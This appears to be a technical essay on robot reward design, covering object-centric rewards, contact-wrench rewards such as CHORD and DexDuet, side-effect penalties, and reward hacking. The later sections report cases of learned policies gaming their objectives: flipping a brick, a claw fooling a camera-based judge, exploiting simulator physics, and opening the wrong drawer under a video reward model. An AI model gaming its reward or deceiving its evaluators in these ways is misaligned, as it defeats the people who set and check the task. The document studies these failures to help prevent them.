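An object-centric reward ignores the robot's body, so it also ignores how the body produced an effect. Often this doesn't matter, since few people care which fingers hold a mug on its way to the coaster. But someone about to drink from the mug would rather the robot held it by the handle than with its fingers inside the rim.

### Equal scenes, equal rewards

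Take two executions of a task that pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and s′₀, s′₁, …, s′_T. Suppose their scene descriptions match at every step, so φ(sₜ) = φ(s′ₜ) for every t. Their total rewards are

G = Σ γᵗ R(φ(sₜ)) and G′ = Σ γᵗ R(φ(s′ₜ)).

Every term in the first sum equals the corresponding term in the second, so G = G′. The reward therefore cannot favor the first execution, which would require G > G′.

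The proof holds for any R, whether it is a hand-written formula, a neural network or code from a language model. Adding a memory of earlier scenes doesn't help, because identical sequences of scenes produce identical memories. More demonstrations don't help either, because they can change R but not φ.

If a robot moves the mug 30 cm to the coaster in steps of 10 cm, its total under the first section's mug reward is −60 whether it holds the handle or puts its fingers inside the rim. Adding the mug's height, tilt and speed to the scene description still leaves the two totals equal if the mug moves identically both times. Some systems add terms that depend on the robot, such as Dex-One2Many's penalty for large actions. These can make the totals differ, but for reasons unrelated to what the person wants.

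The reward can still favour one grip indirectly if the grip affects what happens to the mug. Suppose a dropped mug stays 20 cm from the coaster, giving a total reward of −90 instead of −60. If the robot drops the mug in 5% of attempts with the handle grip and 20% with the rim grip, the average totals are −61.5 and −66. The handle grip earns more reward only because it is more secure. If the rim grip were more secure, the same reward would favour putting fingers inside the rim.

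A robot can also match an object's motion while gripping it poorly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which people remotely controlled a robot to try to reproduce recorded demonstrations. With a kitchen mixer and a waffle iron, the operators often learned to move the object along roughly the right path, but their grasps were fragile. Small errors in the place, timing or force of a contact frequently made the task fail.

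### Where the manner shows

Whether a richer scene description can solve the problem depends on where the manner leaves a trace.

| Where the manner shows | Examples | What φ would have to include | Consequence for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the object's motion | Carrying soup level; setting a glass down slowly | The object's tilt and speed throughout | It still ignores the body |
| In contact and force | Holding a mug by its handle; not crushing a paper cup | Where the body touches the object, in which direction it pushes and how hard | It depends on the body wherever the body touches an object |
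| Only in the agent | Waving; passing a dish with the right hand | The agent's posture, or which hand it uses | It suits only bodies with corresponding parts |

The way a task was done is easiest to recover when it shows in the object's motion. A reward for carrying soup could require the bowl to stay within a few degrees of level at every step, whatever is carrying it. A recorded path can include such requirements without anyone stating them, as the plate's path included its tilt against the box.

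A reward that depends on contact does not meet the strict definition of an object-centric reward, φ(b, w) = φ(b′, w), because whether a finger touches the mug depends on the body b. A weaker condition would require the two values to be equal only when b and b′ touch the objects in the same places with the same forces. A finger and a stick pushing equally hard on the same spot would then still earn the same reward, but gripping a mug by the handle could earn a different reward from gripping it by the rim.

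The object's material also matters. Squeezing a paper cup too hard dents it, so a description that includes the cup's shape would reveal the mistake. A ceramic mug doesn't visibly change until it breaks, and a peach may show no bruise until hours after the robot has finished. (Knocking over something nearby is a different problem, because that is an effect on the scene and a longer list of objects would include it.)

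Waving doesn't require moving any object, so the scene description stays constant and a perfect wave earns the same reward as standing still. Passing a dish with the right hand does move an object, but the left hand can move it along the same path and earn the same reward. For a two-armed robot, the description could include a label for the arm used and leave out the rest of the robot's posture. A one-armed robot could not earn the part of the reward that depends on that label.

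### Preferences that need a memory

Even a reward that depends on the robot's whole body can't express every preference about how the robot does a task. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A ranking of trajectories can depend on how the robot reaches its goal. They proved that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

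One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the robot's position. A similar problem arises when a two-armed robot moves two mugs, one after the other, and its owner wants it to use the same arm for both but doesn't mind which. The state records which mugs the robot has moved, but not which arm it used.

Let x₁ be the reward for moving the first mug with the left arm and y₁ the reward for using the right. Let x₂ and y₂ be the corresponding rewards for the second mug, after discounting. Using the left arm twice must beat switching from left to right, so

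x₁ + x₂ > x₁ + y₂, which means x₂ > y₂.

Using the right arm twice must beat switching from right to left, so

y₁ + y₂ > y₁ + x₂, which means y₂ > x₂.

Both can't be true, so no such reward exists, even though it could depend on which arm was moving at each step.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general condition. A Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if the set includes every combination of the actions those policies take in each state. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, either arm is acceptable for each mug, so the two mixed policies are optimal too.

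The remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state also records which arm moved the first mug, the reward for moving the second can depend on whether the same arm moves it. A reward machine provides this memory through a small set of internal states that change as events occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard learning algorithms work. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), a robot in an office earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three sub-tasks, but only if it completes them in the right order.

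If both arms move the mugs identically, even a complete record of the mugs' positions doesn't show which arm was used. This preference therefore needs both a description of the agent and a memory of it.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and their share grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets may not resemble what people want from robots, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

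Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. This bears on transfer between bodies, but the environments must share the same states and actions, so the theorem fits two arms with the same joints and different motors better than it fits a hand and a stick. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward for any finite set of such environments, if one exists.

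*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a later result by Bowling and colleagues that identifies exactly which preferences over policies a Markov reward can represent. Under two assumptions about how preferences relate to outcomes, these are the preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The result allows policies to depend on the whole history of observations.

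### Copying actions and copying results

A robot with an object-centric reward does what psychologists call emulation, which aims at the same result by any means, as opposed to imitation, which copies the action.

People often copy more than the actions needed to produce an effect. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes experiments in which a demonstrator took a prize out of a transparent puzzle box and included steps that visibly did nothing. Three- and four-year-old children copied the useless steps, and later studies found the same in adults. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skipped them. When the mechanism is hidden, however, chimpanzees copy all the steps about as often as children do, according to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*.

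A step that seems pointless may have a purpose the observer can't see. For example, a cook who warms a teapot with hot water and then empties it leaves the pot looking just as it did before. A reward based on the final scene would let a robot skip this step even if the tea turned out worse.

Copying everything is no better as a general rule, since some actions reflect only the demonstrator's circumstances. Someone who closes a drawer with a hip while carrying two plates probably does so only because their hands are full. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether 14-month-old infants take such circumstances into account. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. For some infants her hands were free, and for others she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. The infants copied the head touch much more often when her hands were free. Gergely and colleagues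 concluded that the infants had judged whether the adult had a good reason to use her head.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) replicated the difference in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*. Of 14 infants in each condition, 10 copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 when her hands were occupied. But the researchers suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had simply distracted the infants. In another condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so the infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as occupied during the demonstration, yet 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch.

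This result is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, which predicts little copying whenever the hands are occupied. In a further test, placing red smileys beside an adult whose hands were free lowered copying to 8 of 15, but the difference from the original condition could be due to chance. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also found no evidence that infants reason about the demonstrator's circumstances. It discusses another explanation, that infants copy more when the adult's posture matches the one they would use themselves, with hands resting on the table. Beisert and colleagues object that this can't explain their warm-up result, where the postures didn't match.

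Infants may not draw the inference, but a reward designer reasonably can. Whether the demonstrator had a free hand helps show whether they chose to produce the effect that way. A scene description limited to the objects omits this evidence, so no method that learns only from such descriptions can use it.

### Describing contact from the object's side

CHORD, a July 2026 system from Zhu and colleagues, is designed to preserve the mechanics of a contact without copying the person's hand. It compares the pushes and twists that the person's hand and the robot's hand could each apply to an object. Two hands with different shapes and numbers of fingers can match if their contacts could move the object in the same ways.

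Rewarding the robot instead for touching the object where the person did can fail, as Zhu and colleagues show with the lid of a box. The person's thumb lifts the lid from underneath. A reward for nearby contact guides the robot to a point close to the thumb's, but on a surface nearly at right angles to the one the thumb pushes, so pushing there doesn't lift the lid.

CHORD instead takes two things from each human contact: its position p on the object, and the surface normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. A contact can push along the normal and, because of friction, slightly to either side of it. CHORD represents these possibilities by eight forces f, each one unit strong. Each force gives a contact wrench,

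w = (f, p × f),

where the first three numbers describe the push and the last three the twist.

A human hand and a robot hand may produce different numbers of wrenches in no particular order, so CHORD can't compare them one by one. It uses a support function, which gives the most that any of the contacts can contribute in a chosen direction u:

σ(u) = max (u · w), taken over all the wrenches w.

CHORD calculates this for the same 512 directions for both hands. With σ_h for the human supports and σ_r for the robot's, the reward is

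r = exp(−[‖max(0, (1 − β)σ_h − σ_r)‖² + ‖max(0, σ_r − (1 + β)σ_h)‖²] / v).

The first part penalises too little support, and the second penalises too much. β is a tolerance, and v sets how quickly the reward falls. In the formula as printed, the lower limit is above the upper one when a human support is negative, so with any nonzero tolerance even an exact match loses some reward. CHORD also penalises the robot for missing a contact altogether or making one that the person didn't make.

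### A planar example

An open box, 20 cm square with walls 1 cm thick, lies on a table. Seen from above, its centre is at (0, 0), with x running to the right, y running away from the viewer, and one unit equal to 10 cm. The contacts are frictionless. In two dimensions, a wrench has three components, (f_x, f_y, τ). A force (f_x, f_y) applied at (x, y) produces a torque τ = xf_y − yf_x, and positive values turn the box anticlockwise.

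The person pushes the outside of the left wall to the right, near the back corner, at (−1, 0.9). The wrench is (1, 0, −0.9), which moves the box to the right and turns it clockwise. The table compares this push with three robot contacts. It uses only four directions, a tolerance of zero and v = 1, so the reward is exp(−‖σ_h − σ_r‖²).

| Contact | Distance from the person's contact | Wrenches | Support to the right, towards the viewer, clockwise, anticlockwise | Reward |
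|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, outside the left wall | – | (1, 0, −0.9) | 1, 0, 0.9, −0.9 | – |
| Finger outside the back wall at (−0.9, 1) | 1.4 cm | (0, −1, 0.9) | 0, 1, −0.9, 0.9 | 0.0002 |
| Finger inside the right wall at (0.9, 0.9) | 19 cm | (1, 0, −0.9) | 1, 0, 0.9, −0.9 | 1.00 |
| Two fingers outside the left wall at (−1, 0.7) and (−1, 0.9) | 2 cm and 0 cm | (1, 0, −0.7) and (1, 0, −0.9) | 1, 0, 0.9, −0.7 | 0.96 |

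The finger on the back wall is just around the corner of the box from the person's finger, but it turns the box the opposite way and earns almost nothing. The finger inside the box is 19 cm away and earns the full reward, because pushing outward on the right wall has exactly the same effect as pushing inward on the left one. A reward for contact position would score the back-wall finger higher than the inside one. The pair of fingers nearly matches the single finger, although the number of contacts differs.

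### How well the wrench reward works

Zhu and colleagues tested the contact reward on 60 simulated tasks with two robot hands, training each version three times. All versions had the same rewards for following the object's path and for imitating the human hands. Tracking AUC is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the object stayed within error limits, averaged over a range of limits.

| Contact reward | Tracking AUC | Average hinge error | Average error in the objects' relative position |
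|---|---|---|---|
| Wrenches | 0.918 | 4.3° | 5.1 cm |
| Contact positions | 0.862 | 6.4° | 7.8 cm |
| None | 0.774 | 9.8° | 10.9 cm |

The AUC varied by only 0.02 to 0.04 across training runs, so the ranking is fairly secure. Rewarding contact positions gave more than half of the total improvement, and rewarding wrenches gave the rest. All three scores measure how the objects moved, so they show that contact information helps a robot reproduce an effect, but not that the robot reproduced the manner.

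The wrench reward helped much more when the robot's hand was less like a human one. On 12 tasks with a humanoid robot whose hands have three fingers, policies succeeded 92.5% of the time with the wrench reward and 21.7% with the position reward. For objects with hinges, the rates were 91.4% and 0%. A three-fingered hand often can't touch an object everywhere a five-fingered one did, but it may still be able to push and twist the object in the same ways.

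In the largest test, CHORD averaged 82.12% success over 1,831 tasks. Zhu and colleagues didn't filter the tasks by difficulty and used the same settings for all of them. The success criterion was loose, allowing position errors of up to 15 cm and rotation errors of up to 40 degrees. They chose these limits for their close agreement with human judgements of success, but a mug could miss a 10 cm coaster entirely and still pass. They acknowledge that a small pose error can ruin some tasks but doesn't matter in others.

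Policies with a higher wrench reward tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of about 0.80. An easy task would raise both, so the correlation doesn't show that matching wrenches caused the success.

Most of these demonstrations came from precise motion capture, not ordinary video. When Zhu and colleagues added random errors to the contact points and normals, performance fell noticeably more than when they disturbed only the hand's pose. For noisy demonstrations, they replace the wrench comparison with a simpler reward, also used in Dex-One2Many, that measures the share of directions in which the robot's support is positive. This reward encourages a firm hold but does not depend on how the person held the object. With very noisy data, it worked better than comparing wrenches, though with some loss of dexterity.

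Zhu and colleagues also ran the whole process on a single-camera video of someone using a brush. The resulting policy had a tracking AUC of 0.647, though one video isn't enough to estimate typical performance. Single-camera videos are the easiest demonstrations to collect, but they also provide the least reliable information about contact.

### Gentle and rough grips

CHORD ignores how hard the person pushed. It gives every force in its calculation a strength of one unit, because video doesn't show contact forces and their absolute sizes transfer poorly between bodies and from simulation to reality.

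For a push, the object's motion can partly make up for this, since a harder push usually makes a free object speed up more. A balanced squeeze doesn't change the object's motion. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of a paper cup with 2 newtons each, and then with 40. The forces cancel in both cases, so the cup stays where it is, and the normalised wrenches are the same. If φ consists of the cup's pose and these wrenches, the equal-reward proof applies again, and the reward can't favour the gentle grip over one that crushes the cup. To favour the gentle grip, the reward would need a φ that includes the cup's shape or the strength of the forces.

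Wrenches also don't fully solve the problem of the rim. A mug's handle sticks out from the side, so gripping it usually produces different twists from gripping the rim, and CHORD can tell these grips apart. But two fingers can also hold the mug at the same height either by squeezing it from outside or by spreading against the inside of the rim. In both grips, one finger pushes left and the other pushes right along the same line. The wrenches are identical without friction and differ only slightly with CHORD's low friction setting of 0.1. The difference between these grips matters a lot to the person who will drink from the mug, for reasons that have little to do with mechanics.

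CHORD's other rewards may preserve such details. One rewards the robot for staying close to the human hand's motion, converted to the robot's own joints, and the policy learns only corrections to that motion. So if the person held the handle, the robot starts by trying to do the same. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the wrench reward without hand tracking, so their results don't show how much of the person's way of doing the task the wrench reward preserves by itself. Relying on hand tracking also limits which bodies can be used. A stick could apply some of the right wrenches, but it has no fingers to follow the converted motion.

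### Comparing the hands themselves

*DexDuet*, a system by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (November 2026), makes contact part of the goal. The robot should move the object as the person did, and whenever a human hand holds a part of the object, the corresponding robot hand should hold the same part without sliding.

One of its rewards compares the directions of the palm and fingers relative to the object, as well as the gaps between fingertips. Another compares where each region of the hand, such as the thumb or palm, is closest to the object. If both the human and the robot region touch it, the score for that region is

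exp(−max(0, e − 1)/2),

where e is the distance in centimetres between the two contact points. A robot thumb that touches the rim 8 cm from where the person's thumb held the handle scores exp(−3.5), or about 0.03. This distinguishes a handle grip from a rim grip directly. But a mug's wall is thinner than the 1 cm tolerance, so a fingertip just inside the rim can score the same as one just outside it.

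Zhang and colleagues compared DexDuet with DexMachina, Mandi and colleagues' system, on seven demonstrations with four kinds of robot hand. In 122 pairs of runs, the two systems tracked the object about equally well, with AUC scores within 3 points of each other out of 100. In 117 of these pairs, DexDuet scored higher on a measure of whether the robot's hands kept hold of the same parts as the person's. The median difference was 17.9 points out of 100. In DexMachina's runs, the wrong hand often held a part, or the fingers slid along it.

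These pairs are a practical counterpart to the equal-reward proof, because the objects moved in nearly the same way while the handling clearly differed. DexMachina also rewards contact locations, so this isn't a comparison of training with and without contact rewards. The researchers designed the contact measure themselves, but people who watched the robots mostly agreed with it. Eleven raters each saw 24 of the pairs in which the contact scores differed by at least 10 points. In 251 of 264 judgements, they chose the run with the higher score as more like the human's handling.

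Removing parts of DexDuet confirms that its two contact rewards matter. With both removed, the contact score fell from 80.5 to 49.0 and the tracking score from 89.7 to 76.7. With only the reward for each region's contact removed, the contact score fell to 65.4, but the tracking score fell only to 86.4. A test that measured only the object's path would have missed most of that loss.

DexDuet also scored higher than CHORD on 30 tasks with a three-fingered humanoid, with 77.4 for tracking and 72.6 for contact. The better version of CHORD, which Zhang and colleagues retrained with the same amount of simulated practice, scored 39.8 and 16.0. Each method had only one training run. DexDuet also uses a separate policy for each hand and gives extra practice on difficult parts of a demonstration, so the gap doesn't show that comparing hands is better than comparing wrenches.

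The main limitation of DexDuet's approach is that the robot needs parts that correspond to those of a human hand. For a hand with fewer fingers, DexDuet matches each robot finger to a human one and ignores the remaining human fingers. It doesn't define a match for a suction cup or a stick. But the reward can preserve some details of how the person did the task that no description of the object contains, including which hand holds what.

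DexDuet doesn't distinguish gentle from rough handling any better than CHORD does. It penalises contact force only above 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50 kg load. A simulator calculates these forces, so a designer could set the limit at 5 newtons for a paper cup. That limit would come from the designer's knowledge of paper cups, not from the video, and would work only if the simulated forces were realistic.

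### Adding touch to the demonstration

A demonstration can include force if the person wears or holds a sensor. In *OCRA* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, March 2026), a person performs delicate tasks with a hand-held gripper. A camera inside each finger pad records how a soft layer deforms, and software converts these images into forces. Two ordinary cameras film the objects.

OCRA trains a policy by imitation, without a reward. The policy uses the objects' 3D shapes and tactile images to predict how the object should move next and how hard the gripper should press. A controller then adjusts the robot's grip to match the predicted force. Part of the system learns to interpret touch from a million tactile images before training on individual tasks.

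Wang and colleagues tested the system with and without touch on three tasks, with ten trials each.

| Task | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Move a fragile cup without visibly deforming it | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sort cups by weight | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Sort similar objects by texture | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The overall difference, 90% against 40%, is strong evidence that touch provides information the cameras miss. However, the two sorting tasks depend mainly on identifying an object. Only the fragile cup task tests gentle handling, and its difference of three trials could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues report that without touch the grip force was inconsistent and sometimes deformed the cup, which is consistent with the robot lacking information about force.

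The same measurements could be used in a reward, for example by penalising the robot for pressing harder than the demonstrator did. This would restore the distinction that CHORD's normalisation removes, at least for robots whose grip forces are comparable to those of the hand-held gripper. But the measurements require new recordings made with special equipment, so they can't be taken from existing videos of people doing chores with their bare hands.

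## Side effects and loopholes in rewards defined on a few objects

A reward based on a short list of objects can go wrong even when it doesn't matter how the robot moves them. The robot may cause a side effect by damaging something that isn't on the list. It may also find a loophole that lets it earn the reward without doing the task.

### Objects missing from the list

Suppose a glass of water stands between the mug and the coaster, 14 cm from where the mug starts, and the robot can move the mug up to 10 cm per step. Pushing the mug through the glass takes three steps, and the mug reward adds up to −30 − 20 − 10 − 0 = −60. Going around the glass takes four steps, and the reward adds up to −30 − 25.3 − 16.1 − 6.3 − 0 ≈ −78. The scene description contains only the mug and the coaster, so breaking the glass does not lower the reward, and the straight route scores about 18 higher.

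*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats everything else as unimportant, so the robot can do major damage for a tiny gain on the task. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage.

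A demonstration can offer some protection. If the person in the video carried the mug round the glass, a path-following reward penalises the robot for moving the mug straight into the glass. This works only while the glass stands where it did in the video. The reward also tracks only the mug, so the robot's elbow could still hit the glass.

### Penalising other changes

A more general remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment, so that the robot receives

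r − β · d(s, s′).

Here d measures how much the current state s differs from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty needs a fuller description of the scene than the task reward does. If φ includes only the mug and coaster, breaking a glass doesn't change φ, so no penalty calculated from φ can register the damage.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the difference by what the robot can no longer do:

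d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all |S| possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the mug is either on or off the coaster, and the glass is either intact or broken. In the baseline scene, the glass is intact.

| State x | Reachable from the baseline | Reachable after the glass breaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
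| Mug off, glass intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug on, glass intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug off, glass broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mug on, glass broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking the glass gives d = 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the mug gives d = 0 because the robot can move it back. If the penalty applies once, at the step that breaks the glass, any β above 36 outweighs the 18 points the robot gains from the straight route.

With a second glass on the table, there are eight states. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one glass and 0.75 for breaking both. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so a robot that had already broken one glass would have no reason to avoid breaking the other.

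If the baseline for measuring side effects is the starting scene, the robot is also penalized for changes other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simple simulation on a board of squares. In their sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

Another option is to compare the scene with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In a second gridworld, an agent trained with this comparison earned its reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put the vase back so that it broke, as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the scene with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and by including delayed consequences. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline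 worked well in all three of their main gridworlds.

The exact method is much harder to use in a real kitchen. It compares every pair of states, and even 20 objects with 10 possible positions each have 10²⁰ arrangements. It also needs a simulator to work out the baseline.

The penalty also makes the reward depend on the robot's body again. Suppose the glass tips over without breaking and the water spills onto the floor. A gripper can stand the glass up again, so d is 0 unless the state includes the water. A stick can't stand it up, so d is 0.5 for the same accident.

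Reachability also doesn't distinguish the changes people want from the ones they don't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette. Broken eggs and broken glasses are equally irreversible, so the penalty weight β has to be low enough that the cooking reward outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but high enough to protect the glasses. Moving someone's laptop to another room is reversible, so the simplest version of the penalty allows it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning the weights from human feedback, so people still have to supply the preferences.

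Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter rule in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers and, in one version, withheld the reward if either other drawer moved more than 1 mm. The starting policy had succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those it had also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. After training with the rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512. A looser limit might have worked, but someone would have to decide how much movement is acceptable for each object.

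### The flipped brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a well-known loophole. A simulated arm had to stack one Lego brick on another, and it received a reward of 1 for every step in which the bricks were stacked. A robot moving at random almost never manages this, so the researchers added a smaller reward of 0.25 for having the first brick at least 3 cm above the table. They assumed the arm would have to hold the brick to do this. In one version, the robot earned this reward by flipping the brick over instead, because the software measured the height at the wrong point on the brick.

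DeepMind (2020) describes a reward based on the height of the brick's underside and suggests that the reward grew with that height. Krakovna later clarified in *Specification gaming* that the robot received a fixed reward once the underside was high enough.

| Brick | Height of underside | Original reward | Reward if the brick must also be upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 0 | 0 |
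| Upright in the gripper | 5 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Upside down on the table | 3.5 cm | 0.25 | 0 |
| Upright on a 4 cm ledge, not held | 4 cm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under this reward, a robot earns more by stacking the bricks than by flipping one. In a 150-step attempt, it earns at least 100 if the bricks are stacked for the last 100 steps, but only 32.5 if a brick is upside down for the last 130. However, flipping is far easier to discover, and a robot that has found it already receives a steady reward.

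The missing variable is orientation. Requiring the top of the brick to be above its underside removes the reward for flipping, but the last row of the table shows that a robot could still push the brick up onto a ledge. Also requiring two fingers to touch the brick would prevent this only until the robot learned to rest two fingers on the brick while the ledge supported it. Each new variable reduces the number of unwanted scenes that pass the test, but the designer has to anticipate the need for it.

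Popov and colleagues ran into other failures while designing the reward. Some robots learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Others didn't stack the brick at all, because letting go ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that meets the literal objective but not the intended one. *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026) reports a case in a robot that catches and clamps swinging pipes. An early policy learned to close the clamps too soon, which lowered the speed at contact by 18% but raised the clamps' impact force by 22%.

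### Where the fault lies

The flipped brick resulted from a misspecified reward, which tested the wrong thing even though the simulator had the brick's exact position. Similar failures can come from the tracker or the simulator, and these need different checks.

| Source of the loophole | What goes wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The measurements are right, but the test accepts unwanted scenes | A flipped brick counts as lifted | Have people judge the highest-scoring attempts |
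| Tracker | The objects aren't where the software places them | The tracker follows a reflection of the mug | Compare its estimates with a camera or markers that the reward doesn't use |
| Simulator | The objects do what the reward asks, but real ones wouldn't | Fingers grip a surface that is slippery in reality | Replay the same actions with different physics, then try them on a real robot |

A tracking error becomes a loophole if the robot can cause it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which people watched a robot claw from one camera angle and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only appeared to be holding it. Software that estimates object positions from one camera could have the same weakness.

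Several recent papers describe tracking errors that a robot might learn to cause:

- *H2RBench* (2026) reports that CoTracker's points can drift to unrelated parts of the image once an object is inside a container.
- *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning* (2026) found that a tracker can jump to another object of the same kind when one passes in front of the other.
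- In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), the software mistook a reflection in the table for a cube, and the wrong pose passed the system's confidence test.

These are ordinary errors, and none of the three papers reports a policy that learned to produce them. But if a certain gripper movement made the mug's tracked position jump towards the coaster, training would reinforce that movement. HuDOR is exposed to this risk because its reward is calculated from live tracking, although an hour of practice with restricted movements gives the policy little chance to find such a movement. Human2Sim2Robot and Dex-One2Many avoid the risk by practising in simulation with exact object poses.

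A check on the tracker may catch only large errors. On the real robot, Lum and colleagues' Human2Sim2Robot compares the outline implied by the estimated pose with a new mask of the object once a second. It restarts the tracker if the overlap is less than a tenth of the total area the two cover. For a mug with a rectangular outline 8 cm wide, an estimate 6.5 cm too far to one side would still pass. The check can therefore detect a lost mug, but it can't verify a reward that depends on a few centimetres.

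Some Human2Sim2Robot policies also exploited inaccurate physics in the simulator. Lum and colleagues give the simulated friction of the table and the fixed objects as an example, but they don't report how many failures it caused.

These policies learned to exploit the simulator even though the researchers varied friction by up to 30% during training. Suppose the simulator's friction coefficient is 0.5, so training covers 0.35 to 0.65. A finger that presses on a surface with 10 newtons can then push sideways with at least 3.5 newtons before it slips. If the real coefficient is 0.3, the finger slips at 3 newtons, and a movement that always worked in training can fail. Varying a setting protects against errors within the chosen range, but not against larger errors or physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

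*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more precise check called SimuGuard. The tool records everything the robot's motors did in an attempt, replays it exactly, and then replays it again with one physics setting changed. If the outcome changes, it depended on that setting.

One study found that PhysX, a widely used physics engine, sometimes registers an overlap of about 2 cm between an object and the thin wall of its container even though the two aren't touching. The engine then separates them so violently that the object flies out. In one attempt, a can that the robot had placed correctly in a basket went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step. On five tasks with containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures involved this type of error.

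Comparing physics engines can also reveal such errors. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present. The can flew out in 91% of them in PhysX with the benchmark's settings, compared with 5% in another engine, MuJoCo.

Most of these errors made policies look worse than they were, and Zhou and colleagues didn't study policies trained to exploit them. But in another benchmark, they also found objects that stuck to an open gripper. A robot trained there could learn to lift things without gripping them and earn the same reward as for a proper grasp. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce a policy's seemingly impossible behaviour. If it can, the simulator is probably at fault.

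### Loopholes in rewards learned from video

Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment provides the best recent measurements of reward hacking in robots. They trained the robot with Robometer, a model that estimates from a video whether an attempt achieved the written instruction. The main loophole was to open the wrong drawer. They compared Robometer with the simulator's measure of whether the middle drawer was open, and with a modified version of Robometer described below.

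Each training run used 5,040 simulated attempts. The researchers then tested the policies on 512 simulated starting scenes and in 120 real-robot trials per row.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
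| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Modified Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate, but it also nearly doubled how often the simulated robot opened the wrong drawer and nearly tripled how often the real robot did. The success rate alone would not have shown this. Another video model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect in simulation. Training with the simulator's measure raised the success rate and hardly changed wrong-drawer failures.

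This could happen even though Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly lower than successes. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts 0.32, because most other failures involved little progress. In theory, training that limits how far a policy may move from its starting point should multiply the share of each kind of attempt by exp(λ × score), where λ is the strength of the training, and then rescale the shares to total 100%.

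Based on the averages, the remaining failures must have scored about 0.18. If every attempt of a given kind had that kind's average score, then with λ = 1 the share of successes would rise from 17% to 23% and the share of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while the share of low-scoring failures would fall.

This also explains why the usual accuracy test didn't reveal the problem. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

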